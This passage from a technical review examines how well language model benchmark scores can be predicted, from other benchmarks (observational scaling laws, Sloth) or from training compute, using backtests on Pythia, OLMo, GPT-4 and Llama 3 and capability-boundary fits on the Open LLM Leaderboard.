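The table gives RMSEs in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors in the charts. The last two columns come from the updated charts of September 2024, which add the 20 models that Ruan and colleagues collected after registering their formulas.

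| Task | Compute | Three components | Compute, updated | Three components, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, plain prompting | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |

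In the original test, predictions from the components had between a third and a half of the error of predictions from compute on every task. Some models, such as Mistral-7B, have no published compute figure, so they could be included only in the component fits. These few extra models are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

The updated columns are stronger evidence, since the formulas were public before the new models came out. The updated charts give one test error per task, which may cover the new models alone or the old and new ones together. Either way, an increase means the formula did worse on the new models than on the old ones. For the components, the error rose on five tasks and fell on the two arithmetic tasks, and it never exceeded 11 points. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues fixed what they call a minor issue, which slightly changed their numbers, so the final formulas may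 differ a little from those registered in May.

They single out the prediction for plain prompting on GSM8K as "a bit off". Its error nearly doubled, from 2.7 to 5.1 points. That is still the smallest updated error in the table, but scores on this task are low, so a 5-point error matters more than it would on an easier task.

### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

The components predicted scores poorly on a task involving transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet. The RMSE was about 31 points on a score that measures overlap with a reference answer. Compute did far worse, at 65 points, but a curve based only on the number of parameters got 30. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the eight input benchmarks may not cover the skill this task needs. This is a general weakness of the method, which can only use abilities that show up in the inputs.

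Compute predicted scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) reasonably well. With plain prompting, its error was 8 points, compared with 5 for the components, but with chain-of-thought prompting its error was 6 points, compared with 10. Ruan and colleagues think that averaging over many tasks may remove noise that makes compute curves less accurate on other benchmarks. If so, compute should predict broad averages better than scores on single narrow tasks.

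Compute also predicted 3-digit subtraction scores better than the components did when the compute limit was the usual one instead of a quarter of it. Its error was 5 points, against 18 for the components. The paper describes the components as still better in this easier version of the arithmetic tests, but that is true only of the other three tasks it tried.

They also fitted new formulas for three of the harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The formulas using the components had errors of 3 points on GPQA, 5 on MATH Level 5 and 4 on BBH, while those using compute had errors of 5, 11 and 16. The paper prints compute limits of 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP for these tests, all below the usual limit, although it says the harder tasks needed a larger one. The exponent is probably a misprint, since with 10^22 the limits would be exactly two, three and one times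 the usual one.

### Many cutoffs

A single compute limit can favour one method by luck, so Ruan and colleagues repeated the test with different limits, holding out between 60% and 5% of the models. They plotted the test error against the held-out share and compared the areas under the curves. For each of the four "emergent" tasks, they did this once with a limit on compute and once with a limit on the target score, which makes eight comparisons.

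Three components had a smaller area than compute in seven of the eight comparisons. The areas were almost equal in one of the seven, word unscrambling with a limit on the score, at 0.0116 for the components and 0.0118 for compute. In the other six, the area for compute was 1.7 to 3.5 times as large. The components also predicted better than compute in all three comparisons on GSM8K.

The exception was the Persian task with a limit on compute, where the area for the components was about twice that for compute. A single component did best there, with a third of the area for compute. This is probably because few of the smaller models score above chance in Persian. When nearly all the fitting data are near chance, they provide little information for estimating three slopes, so a formula with one slope is safer.

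The accuracy of the predictions also depends on which models are used for fitting. Because running a new benchmark on 47 models is expensive, Ruan and colleagues looked for small subsets that would give nearly the same predictions. They chose models based only on how spread out their components are, which requires no scores on the target benchmark. On GSM8K with chain of thought, the error was 7 points with all 47 models, 11 with 12 models chosen this way, and 23 with 12 models drawn at random. The random subset did worse than the compute curve fitted to the full set. They report only one random draw of this size, so the exact figure means little, but the method clearly needs a varied set of models.

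### Transfer is different from forecasting

The comparison in the table is uneven because a developer can work out a model's compute before training starts but its components only afterwards. The method predicts an existing model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and it cannot forecast an untrained model's score from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification in July 2024 that their predictions use benchmark scores, not compute. They also list as a limitation that the laws do not directly apply to questions about pre-training.

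Predicting from other benchmark scores lets someone who invents a prompting technique test it on cheap small models and estimate whether the gain will persist in stronger ones. It also lets someone with an expensive agent benchmark estimate a new model's score before paying for the run, and it works for models whose compute is secret. For the two agent benchmarks described earlier, the predictions for held-out models such as GPT-4 had errors of about 1.5 and 6 points, though the test sets were tiny. In the harder 80/20 version, the error was about 8 points.

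Leaked test questions are a particular problem for this method. If a model has seen the MMLU questions in training, its MMLU score is too high, and part of the excess carries over into the prediction. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge they do not account for this. Leaked questions affect a compute curve only if they come from the benchmark it is fitted to.

The best reply to the objection is that compute predicts the components within a family. In each of the 12 families plotted, a straight line in log compute accounts for at least 94% of the variation in PC-1. A developer who has trained several small models could extend the line to a larger model, predict its components, and apply the cross-family formula.

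There are two problems with this. The first is that the families have between three and eight models each, and a straight line through three points often fits closely. The second is that the slopes are between 0.13 and 0.19 in the families of weaker models, such as OPT, Pythia and BLOOM, and between 0.29 and 0.58 in the others. GSM8K and MMLU have the largest weights in PC-1, and weak models score near the floor on both. PC-1 probably rises faster once models score above the floor, in which case a line through the small members of a family would underestimate the large ones.

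Ruan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fitting compute curves to a single family and predicting its larger models. For Qwen1.5, the error was 2 points on word unscrambling and 7 on the Persian task. For OPT, it was 3 points on multiplication and 6 on subtraction, where the OPT models score below about 10% anyway. They judge that each family gave accurate predictions on one task but not the other, and that this method typically needs at least five models per family.

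The second problem, which is worse for forecasters outside the company, is that a new family has no line to extend. At 10^24 FLOP, the existing lines give a PC-1 of 0.43 for Falcon and 0.77 for Qwen1.5. At Llama-2's slope, closing that gap would take about 4.5 times as much compute. Someone who knows only that a new developer will train a model with 10^24 FLOP cannot tell where in this range the model will fall.

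### Sloth: one small model from the new family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, proposed a compromise that needs only one existing model from the family. Like the observational laws, it assumes that a few underlying skills determine all the benchmark scores. Each skill depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

skill = A_f + B1 × log N + B2 × log D + B3 × log N × log D

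The three slopes are the same for all families, and only the intercept A_f varies by family. An S-shaped curve then converts a weighted sum of the skills into each benchmark score.

The shared slopes make it possible to forecast a larger model's skill from a single small model in the same family. Subtracting one model's skill equation from the other's removes A_f, so the larger model's skill equals the smaller model's skill plus a gain that can be estimated from other families.

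The toy curve from the first section rises from 30% at 10^23 FLOP to 50% at 10^24, a slope of 0.85 logits per order of magnitude. Suppose a new family's small model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, scores 40%. Its logit is −0.41, so the forecast for the family's larger model at 10^24 FLOP is −0.41 + 0.85 = 0.44, or 61%. Without the small model's score, the forecast would still be 50%.

Sloth's shared slopes may be compatible with the very different slopes that Ruan and colleagues measured for PC-1. PC-1 is a weighted sum of raw scores, which flatten out near the floor. Sloth accounts for this flattening with an S-shaped curve applied to the skills, so the skills themselves can plausibly grow at similar rates in strong and weak families. The shared skills also help when the small model is at chance on the target benchmark, since its scores on easier benchmarks still carry information about the family.

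To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues collected data on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They held out one family at a time, except for its smallest model, and predicted the scores of the larger members. To limit leaks, when they tested a family's base models, for example, they also removed its instruction-tuned versions, which are the same models further trained to follow instructions.

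Sloth's average errors were often lower than those of other methods, including a single compute curve for all model families, a compute curve with a separate intercept for each family, and a version of Ruan's method that first predicts the principal components from compute. The last of these is the two-step forecast called for in the reply above, so the test suggests that this forecast works less well than modelling the skills directly.

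This was not a backtest, because the fitting data for each held-out family included other families of all ages and sizes. Sloth was therefore fitted with evidence of how much large models gain over small ones. A forecaster predicting the largest model yet trained would have to extend the shared slopes beyond any data. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that the most accurate version of Sloth learns the shape of its S-curve with a small neural network, which may fail for models very different from those in the fitting data.

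They say the method's main limitation is that it needs at least one model from the family. To get around this, they tried a version with one intercept for all families, which could forecast scores for a family that doesn't exist yet. This version was a strong alternative to the shared compute curve on some benchmarks, where it was about as accurate as the full version, but the family intercept still mattered for accuracy on others.

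The fitted skills also suggest why a compute figure loses information. Maia Polo and colleagues named three skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the amount of training text, while knowledge depended strongly on both. Compute is calculated by multiplying the two, so a large model trained on little text can have the same compute as a small model trained on a lot, even though their reasoning scores would differ. The third skill, instruction following, changed far more with instruction tuning than with model size or training text. A score on another benchmark can reflect the effect of instruction tuning, which pre-training compute doesn't include.

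### One factor or several?

PC-1 alone accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, but it misses some differences in what they are good at. For example, CodeLlama-70B and Qwen1.5-72B both took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen scores higher on MMLU (77% to 60%) but CodeLlama scores higher on HumanEval (55% to 45%), so no single number can rank them correctly on both benchmarks.

In the compute split, Ruan and colleagues compared one to four components on the seven tasks in the table and the two agent benchmarks. Using three components gave the lowest error on seven of the nine, and using two gave the lowest error on the rest. PC-1 alone was worse than compute on two tasks. On 3-digit subtraction its error was 60 points, compared with 27 for compute and 13 for three components. A fourth component usually made the predictions worse, and raised the error on GSM8K with chain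 of thought from 7 to 17 points.

The researchers chose three components partly because three gave the best results in most experiments, so the original test errors somewhat understate how inaccurate the method is. The later models are a fairer test because the number of components was already fixed.

Extra components can also make a formula fragile. The subtraction formula depends heavily on PC-3 and, when written in terms of the original benchmarks, multiplies the XWinograd score by 34. XWinograd tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, in several languages. Scoring one percentage point higher on it would raise a model's predicted subtraction score from 50% to 58%. Resolving pronouns seems unlikely to matter that much for subtraction, so the large weight probably reflects peculiarities of the small fitting set.

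Maia Polo and colleagues also got their best predictions with three skills when they combined the two leaderboards. Their comparison is closer to a forecast, because Sloth predicts the skills from a model's size and training text. But they too picked the number of skills after seeing the test errors.

Zhu (2026) examined the question for recent frontier models in *One Capability or Many?*, with hypotheses fixed beforehand. Zhu used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis tests the models itself under a uniform procedure. The leaderboard had scores on all 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation, almost the same share as in Ruan's data from two years earlier. By a standard statistical rule, only one factor was worth keeping.

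Zhu then hid one benchmark's scores at a time and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that use tools. The errors are in standard deviations of the target score, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 |
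| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 |

Other benchmark scores again predicted much better than information available before release. Predictions from three factors were also better than those from the simple average, but only by about 9%. The 95% interval for the difference in squared error excluded zero, and the advantage held on three of the four economic benchmarks. Three factors also predicted better on average across the eight remaining benchmarks.

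Zhu's two results are compatible, because a factor can account for little of the variation across a whole leaderboard and still improve predictions for particular benchmarks, as programming skill does for CodeLlama. Using several factors beat a simple average with linear prediction methods but did worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Zhu also split the 96 configurations at random, so the fitting and test models came from the same period. It is not known whether several factors would still beat a simple average on models released a year later, and the gain is small enough that a modest change in how the benchmarks relate to each other could remove it.

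## How far ahead in compute have the predictions held?

A model's scores on other benchmarks are available only after training, so forecasters who want a prediction before then have to extrapolate a curve of score against compute. Their forecasts usually become less accurate as the compute gap widens between the largest model used to fit the curve and the model being predicted. How quickly accuracy falls depends mainly on where the known scores lie on this S-shaped curve.

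### Forecasting from low scores

Suppose one model scores 2% on a benchmark and a second, trained with ten times as much compute, scores 4%. The logits are −3.89 and −3.18, so a sigmoid through both scores has a slope of 0.71 logits per order of magnitude of compute. For a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as the second, the predicted logit is −3.18 + 3 × 0.71, or about −1.04, which is a score of 26%. If the first model had scored 1% instead of 2%, the slope would be 1.42 and the predicted score would be 75%.

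| Orders of magnitude beyond the larger model | Forecast if the smaller model scored 2% | Forecast if it scored 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 41% |
| 3 | 26% | 75% |

On a test with 100 questions, one more correct answer can raise a score from 1% to 2%. Because the logit stretches low scores, that adds 0.70 logits, while going from 39% to 40% adds 0.04. A single question can therefore change the fitted slope a lot when scores are low, and any error in the slope is multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude of compute to the target.

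A fit that already covers the steep part of the curve is much more stable. Scores of 40% and 60%, again one order of magnitude apart in compute, give a forecast of 94% three orders further on. Changing the 40% to 39% raises that forecast to 95%. The difference is small partly because forecasts near 100% can't rise much further, but even one order ahead the two forecasts are only a point apart, at 77% and 78%.

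The choice of curve also matters more when the known scores are low. Several of the tests below use a power law for the logarithm of the score in place of the sigmoid:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

This curve is also S-shaped and can pass exactly through the same two points. When both curves are fitted to scores of 2% and 4%, this one predicts 17% at three orders of magnitude more compute, and the sigmoid predicts 26%. When they are fitted to 1% and 4%, it predicts 33% and the sigmoid 75%. When they are fitted to 40% and 60%, it predicts 92% and the sigmoid 94%.

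One remedy is to leave out the lowest scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fit their curves only to models that score at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores vary too much. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks. This remedy doesn't work for a benchmark on which every existing model is still near chance.

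### Averages and single tasks on BIG-bench

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (January 2024) was an early study of these forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues report that Owen modelled BIG-bench scores as a function of scaled compute and found that aggregate performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen also found forecasting especially hard before models reach the steep part of the sigmoid curve.

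These findings are consistent because different tasks start to improve at different amounts of compute. An average over many tasks usually includes some that are already improving quickly, so it rises earlier and more gradually than the score on a typical single task.

Ho and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated the difficulty of benchmarks. Few models score high on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data for those benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve. They think this makes their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks somewhat too high, and the estimates are also much less certain. Forecasters therefore tend to have the least useful data for the hardest new tests, which are often the ones they care about most.

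An earlier study of BIG-bench found it much easier to fill gaps among known results than to extrapolate beyond them. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a result from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they split the results randomly into training and test sets, the network's RMSE was below 5 points.

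One of the five tasks the network predicted best was modified arithmetic, which other researchers had singled out for its sudden jumps in performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data included similar records showing the same jump, from other models or from prompts with a different number of examples. A forecaster whose models all fall below the jump has no such records. Even with the random split, larger models' results were harder to predict, including when every size group had the same number of training records.

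### A backtest with a moving compute limit

In their Pythia backtest, Schaeffer and colleagues directly measured how the compute gap between the earlier models and the target affects predictions. The target was the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. To get enough data, they also used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They took eight checkpoints for each of the eight model sizes, excluding some that earlier researchers had identified as abnormal. The data cover about five orders of magnitude of compute.

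They tested every checkpoint on 128 randomly chosen GSM8K problems and measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The formula is the power law from above with an extra constant:

−ln(pass-at-k) = E + A / C^α

For each successively higher limit, they fitted E, A and α to all checkpoints below it, used the formula to predict the target's value from its compute, and compared the prediction with the actual value.

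The forecast error generally fell as the compute limit on the fitted checkpoints rose, then levelled off. For 1 and 100 attempts, forecasts became reliable once the largest fitted checkpoint was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, which meant a limit of roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The relative error then settled at about 10%. For 10,000 attempts, reliable forecasts required checkpoints within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The fitted constants stabilised only when the limit came within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target.

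The 10% error is relative to the logarithm of the success rate, so its size in percentage points depends on the rate itself. If the true rate is 50%, a forecast with a 10% error would be about 47% or 54%. If the true rate is 5%, it would be 3.7% or 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts the success rate is probably high, and at high rates this measure exaggerates small misses. For example, a forecast of 93% for a true rate of 95% has a relative error of around 40%.

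These results come from one model family and one target model. The errors at different compute limits are not independent, because they all involve the same target and mostly the same checkpoints. Even when the limit was two orders of magnitude below the target, the fit used data spanning about three orders of magnitude of compute. Predictions fitted to a narrower range of models would probably not hold as far ahead.

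The fitted constants give another reason for caution. For a single attempt, the fit to all the checkpoints puts E at about 2, which limits the success rate to e^−2, or about 14%, at any amount of compute. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1,800 times as much compute as the Pythia target and scores 96.8% on GSM8K. Meta used different data and further training, so this does not refute the curve for Pythia. But it shows that a formula can predict well over two orders of magnitude and still contain a ceiling that does not hold for models in general.

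Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict success from the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. The constants in this formula stabilized much earlier than those in the others, with models that used up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but the forecasts were about as accurate. Like PC-1, this probability has to be measured on the finished model, so the earlier stability doesn't help anyone forecasting from compute alone.

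### Forecasts within one training recipe

Developers can train small models with the same data and methods they plan to use for a large one. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, did this for two of the institute's OLMo 2 models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). One model had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

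The "ladder" has 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths of time. Training them all took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. The largest ladder model took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute, or 1.9 and 2.3 orders of magnitude more.

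The forecast has two steps. First, a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts the task loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Task loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, and it can improve while the share of correct answers is still near chance. A sigmoid then converts task loss into accuracy. The researchers could use about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 training runs for this second step.

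On MMLU and three common-sense benchmarks (HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the real scores. The average error over all eight benchmarks was larger, 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the forecasts were too low by about 17% of the true score. The four accurate benchmarks could be identified only after the real scores were known, and Bhagia and colleagues had already left out two others, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisier.

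A forecaster can partly tell in advance which benchmarks will have large forecast errors. The researchers measured how much a 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss on each benchmark fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors for the 7-billion-parameter target, with a correlation of 0.82.

The forecasts also depended on the answer format. The researchers counted a model as choosing the answer whose text had the lowest loss. The other common format lists the options and asks for a letter, and models learn to answer this way only at several billion parameters. The whole ladder would have been on the flat part of the curve in that format, so the accurate MMLU forecasts do not apply to MMLU scores measured with lettered answers.

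The Apple study predicted less far ahead but used more runs. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the power law from the first part of this section to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points.

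The two groups disagree about whether the intermediate step helps. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports a separate comparison in which direct forecasts from compute had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step magnifying errors in the predicted loss. Bhagia and colleagues found that predicting accuracy from parameters and tokens in one step gave average errors of more than 30 points. Their targets were much further ahead in compute and they had only 16 finished small models, so each result could be right for its own setting.

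#### GPT-4 and Llama 3

Two companies had earlier reported forecasts across larger gaps in compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The company registered the predictions before training finished.

OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate across problems, which is easy to misread as the average success rate. For two problems with success rates of 10% and 90%, the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 30%, while the ordinary average is 50%. The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, since a success rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty for smaller models.

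The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group of problems. It describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems, but it gives no error figures. The forecast reached three orders of magnitude ahead in compute, but only on problems that even the small models sometimes solved. That may be why it reached further than the Pythia backtest, which used a random sample of problems.

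The same report includes a case where extending the trend would have given a wrong prediction. Hindsight Neglect is a task from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy on it had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecasts the 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge in two steps. Meta extrapolated the loss on correct answers from small models, trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP planned for the large one, then converted the predicted loss into a score. The forecast spanned a 3,800-fold increase in compute, or 3.6 orders of magnitude (Meta rounds this to four), and was slightly too low.

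The conversion from loss to accuracy required a much shorter extrapolation in compute, because Meta added its Llama 2 models for that step. The largest of these used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The data therefore probably already included the steep part of the accuracy curve, so that only the smoother loss curve had to be extrapolated over the full range. The OLMo ladder had no such larger models, which may partly explain its worse result on the same benchmark. Meta shows this forecast for only one benchmark and gives no error figure.

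### Why a fixed recipe helps

In a collection of public models, each score depends on compute and on how well the developer used it. Better training recipes may be more common among the larger models, or among the smaller ones, which would change the slope of the fitted curve. If recipe quality were unrelated to model size, it would only scatter the points around the curve, and adding more models would reduce the problem.

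Suppose that scores rise by 0.8 logits per order of magnitude of compute under every training recipe. The models at 10^22 FLOP use an old recipe, and those at 10^23 use a new one worth an extra 0.4 logits. A curve fitted to both groups together has a slope of 1.2. If the larger models score 10%, later models with the new recipe will score 20% at 10^24 FLOP and 55% at 10^26. The pooled curve predicts 27% and 80%, so its error grows from 7 points to 25. It would be right only if better recipes kept adding 0.4 logits per order of magnitude.

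When every model is trained with the same recipe, the quality of the data and methods is constant and becomes part of the intercept, so the slope reflects only the effect of scale.

The training data seem to be the most important thing to keep fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and pre-training loss have matching capabilities, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. When the Apple researchers switched to training only on C4, a collection of web text, general question answering still improved predictably with compute, but scores on code and maths stayed at chance. In the BIG-bench records, Ye and colleagues found three related Google model families easier to predict than the others, and think this is because their pre-training was similar.

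Even small departures from a training recipe can matter. Training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens, before the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) had fallen as far as planned. Bhagia and colleagues trained the model on another 50 billion tokens, lowering the rate to the planned level, to make it comparable with the ladder.

The fixed recipe in these tests also covers only pre-training, and for the OLMo targets it leaves out the last stage of pre-training. Later training can shift scores substantially, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a forecast that is accurate for the base model may be far off for the version that users get.

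### Tasks that do not follow a smooth trend

Some tasks remain unpredictable even when the recipe is held fixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues that had related task performance to pre-training loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the simple formula that such studies use. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

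Details of the setup can also affect whether a task's scores follow a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both that study and another. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, although both had trained models on C4. One known difference is that the first study gave fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but it did show a trend in the other, which covered a wider range. This is the flat-data problem again, since a forecaster with only the narrow range could have wrongly concluded that the task is unpredictable.

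When researchers compare models trained on different data, the result can depend on which text they use to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared to do better than models trained on C4, another collection, at the same loss when researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code.

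Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by sorting tasks by the shape of their trends. They did not predict the scores of larger held-out models, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. They also count sudden jumps as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate, although a sigmoid can work well once the data include part of the rise. They say their conclusion applies to current practice, which better measurement methods might improve.

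Still, the study by Lourie and colleagues is a reason for caution about the successes above, which all involved some selection. The ladder study left out noisy tasks, OpenAI set aside the hardest problems, Meta showed one benchmark, and the Apple team chose popular benchmarks and dropped scores near chance. These choices are sensible, but they mean the prediction errors were measured on tasks already known to be fairly predictable. For a task picked without such checks, their results suggest there is often no smooth trend to extend.

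### The reach of each design

The distances below run from the largest model or checkpoint used for fitting to the target.

| Test | Distance in compute | Predicted quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, one recipe | up to 6.7 times | accuracy on 12 benchmarks | average error of 2.0 points |
| OLMo 2 ladder, one recipe | about 80 and 200 times | accuracy on 8 benchmarks | average errors of 3.8 and 4.2 points |
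| Pythia, one recipe | about 100 times for 1 or 100 attempts, 30 times for 10,000 | success on GSM8K | about 10% of the logarithm for 1 or 100 attempts |
| GPT-4, one recipe | at least 1,000 times | average log success on selected HumanEval problems | accurate except on the easiest group, no figure given |
| Llama 3, mostly one recipe | 3,800 times for loss, about 50 times for accuracy | accuracy on ARC-Challenge | slightly too low, no figure given |

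The Pythia figure is the distance at which forecasts started to fail as the researchers lowered the limit. The other distances are how far away the targets happened to be, and the same methods might have worked further out or failed soon after. It would therefore be wrong to average the distances or to treat the longest as the general maximum.

Forecasts within a single training run reach less far ahead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses early checkpoints to predict a proxy for benchmark accuracy, rather than accuracy itself, at about four times the compute in pre-training and nearly twice the compute in post-training. In post-training, the average error was 3.8% of the proxy's range. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they provide little evidence about the next generation of models.

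The evidence for predicting another developer's models comes from pooled public models and is weaker. In the compute split by Ruan and colleagues, the test models included Falcon-180B, at about 45 times the compute limit. This is a shorter extrapolation than for the OLMo targets, but the single compute curve had much larger errors on most tasks. The tasks were different, so the recipe is not the only reason for the gap. Their registered test, which went up to Llama 3.1 405B, does not extend this range because its formulas did not predict from compute.

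The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues provides little evidence of how far ahead in compute predictions hold, since some of its test windows covered only two months. They cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take about five years, or less if growth were faster. Other developers' data and methods would also change in that time, and none of the single-recipe tests account for this.

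## Does a curve fitted to one generation of models hold for the next?

Most of the accurate forecasts in the previous section came from tests in which every model had the same training recipe. In practice, developers keep improving their data and methods, so a curve that fits this year's models may be wrong for next year's even at the same training compute. Zhang and colleagues tested this on thousands of open models by fitting curves to the models of one period and checking them on those of the next. The best scores at a given amount of compute barely changed on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on competition maths.

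### Fitting a capability boundary

The Open LLM Leaderboard lists thousands of models, but many were made by further training the same few published base models. Models built on the same base have the same pre-training compute but widely different scores, so no curve based on that compute could predict each score. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the capability boundary (described in the first section), which only 2% of models exceed.

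Minimising squared errors would produce a curve through the average scores. Quantile regression instead uses the uneven penalty mentioned in the first section, called the pinball loss:

penalty = 0.98 × distance, for a model above the curve

penalty = 0.02 × distance, for a model below the curve

Suppose 100 models have the same compute and 5 of them score above the curve. Raising the curve by one point reduces the penalty on those five by 5 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.049 and increases it on the other 95 by 95 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the fit improves. When only 2 models remain above the curve, the reduction and the increase are both 0.0196, and raising the curve further no longer helps. Minimizing the penalty therefore places the curve at the 98th percentile.

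The best of 200 models tends to score higher than the best of 20, even if the models are no better on the whole. Because the number of models changes from period to period, tracing the highest score at each level of compute would be simpler but could show progress where there was none.

### Three tests, each one quarter ahead

The first period runs from mid-2022 to June 2024, and the other three are the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. The percentages below are the boundaries' values at 10^24 FLOP when they fitted all the periods together.

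| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Coverage error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | too many models above, to a lesser extent |
| BBH | 70.0% | within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | within 2 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | too many models above |
| MuSR | 53.5% | within 2 points |
| GPQA | 42.4% | within 2 points |

The average errors mentioned in the first section come from dividing the compute range into bins and measuring coverage in each. The bins matter because errors at different compute levels can cancel. Suppose a flat line has none of 100 small models above it and 4 of 100 large ones. Overall, 2% are above the line, as intended, but coverage is 2 points too high for the small models and 2 points too low for the large ones.

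| Type of boundary | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.0062 |
| Separate level for each bin | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.0050 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.0049 |

The sigmoid's coverage error was only 0.4 points higher on the next period's models than on the models used to fit it. A more flexible curve did no better, so the sigmoid seems adequate for this range of compute.

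However, coverage error can be low even for a line that doesn't show what models can do. A line drawn at 100% would have no models above it, so its coverage would be 2 points too high in every bin. Its average error would be 2.0%, lower than the sigmoid's 2.2%. Pinball loss is a better guide here because it increases with a model's distance from the line. A model that scores 40% would lie 60 points below the line and add a penalty of 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's average.

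The boundaries are meant to cover 98% of models, so coverage can be at most 2 points too high, and "within 2 points" is a demanding standard only when coverage is too low. An independent reanalysis, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, rewrote the fitting program from the paper's equations and ran it on the published scores. For the four stable benchmarks, it gives an average coverage error of +1.4 points, so only about 0.6% of later models exceeded the old boundaries, which were if anything slightly too high. For MATH Level 5 and IFEval together, the average error was −2.5 points, so about 4.5% of later models exceeded boundaries meant to be exceeded by only 2%.

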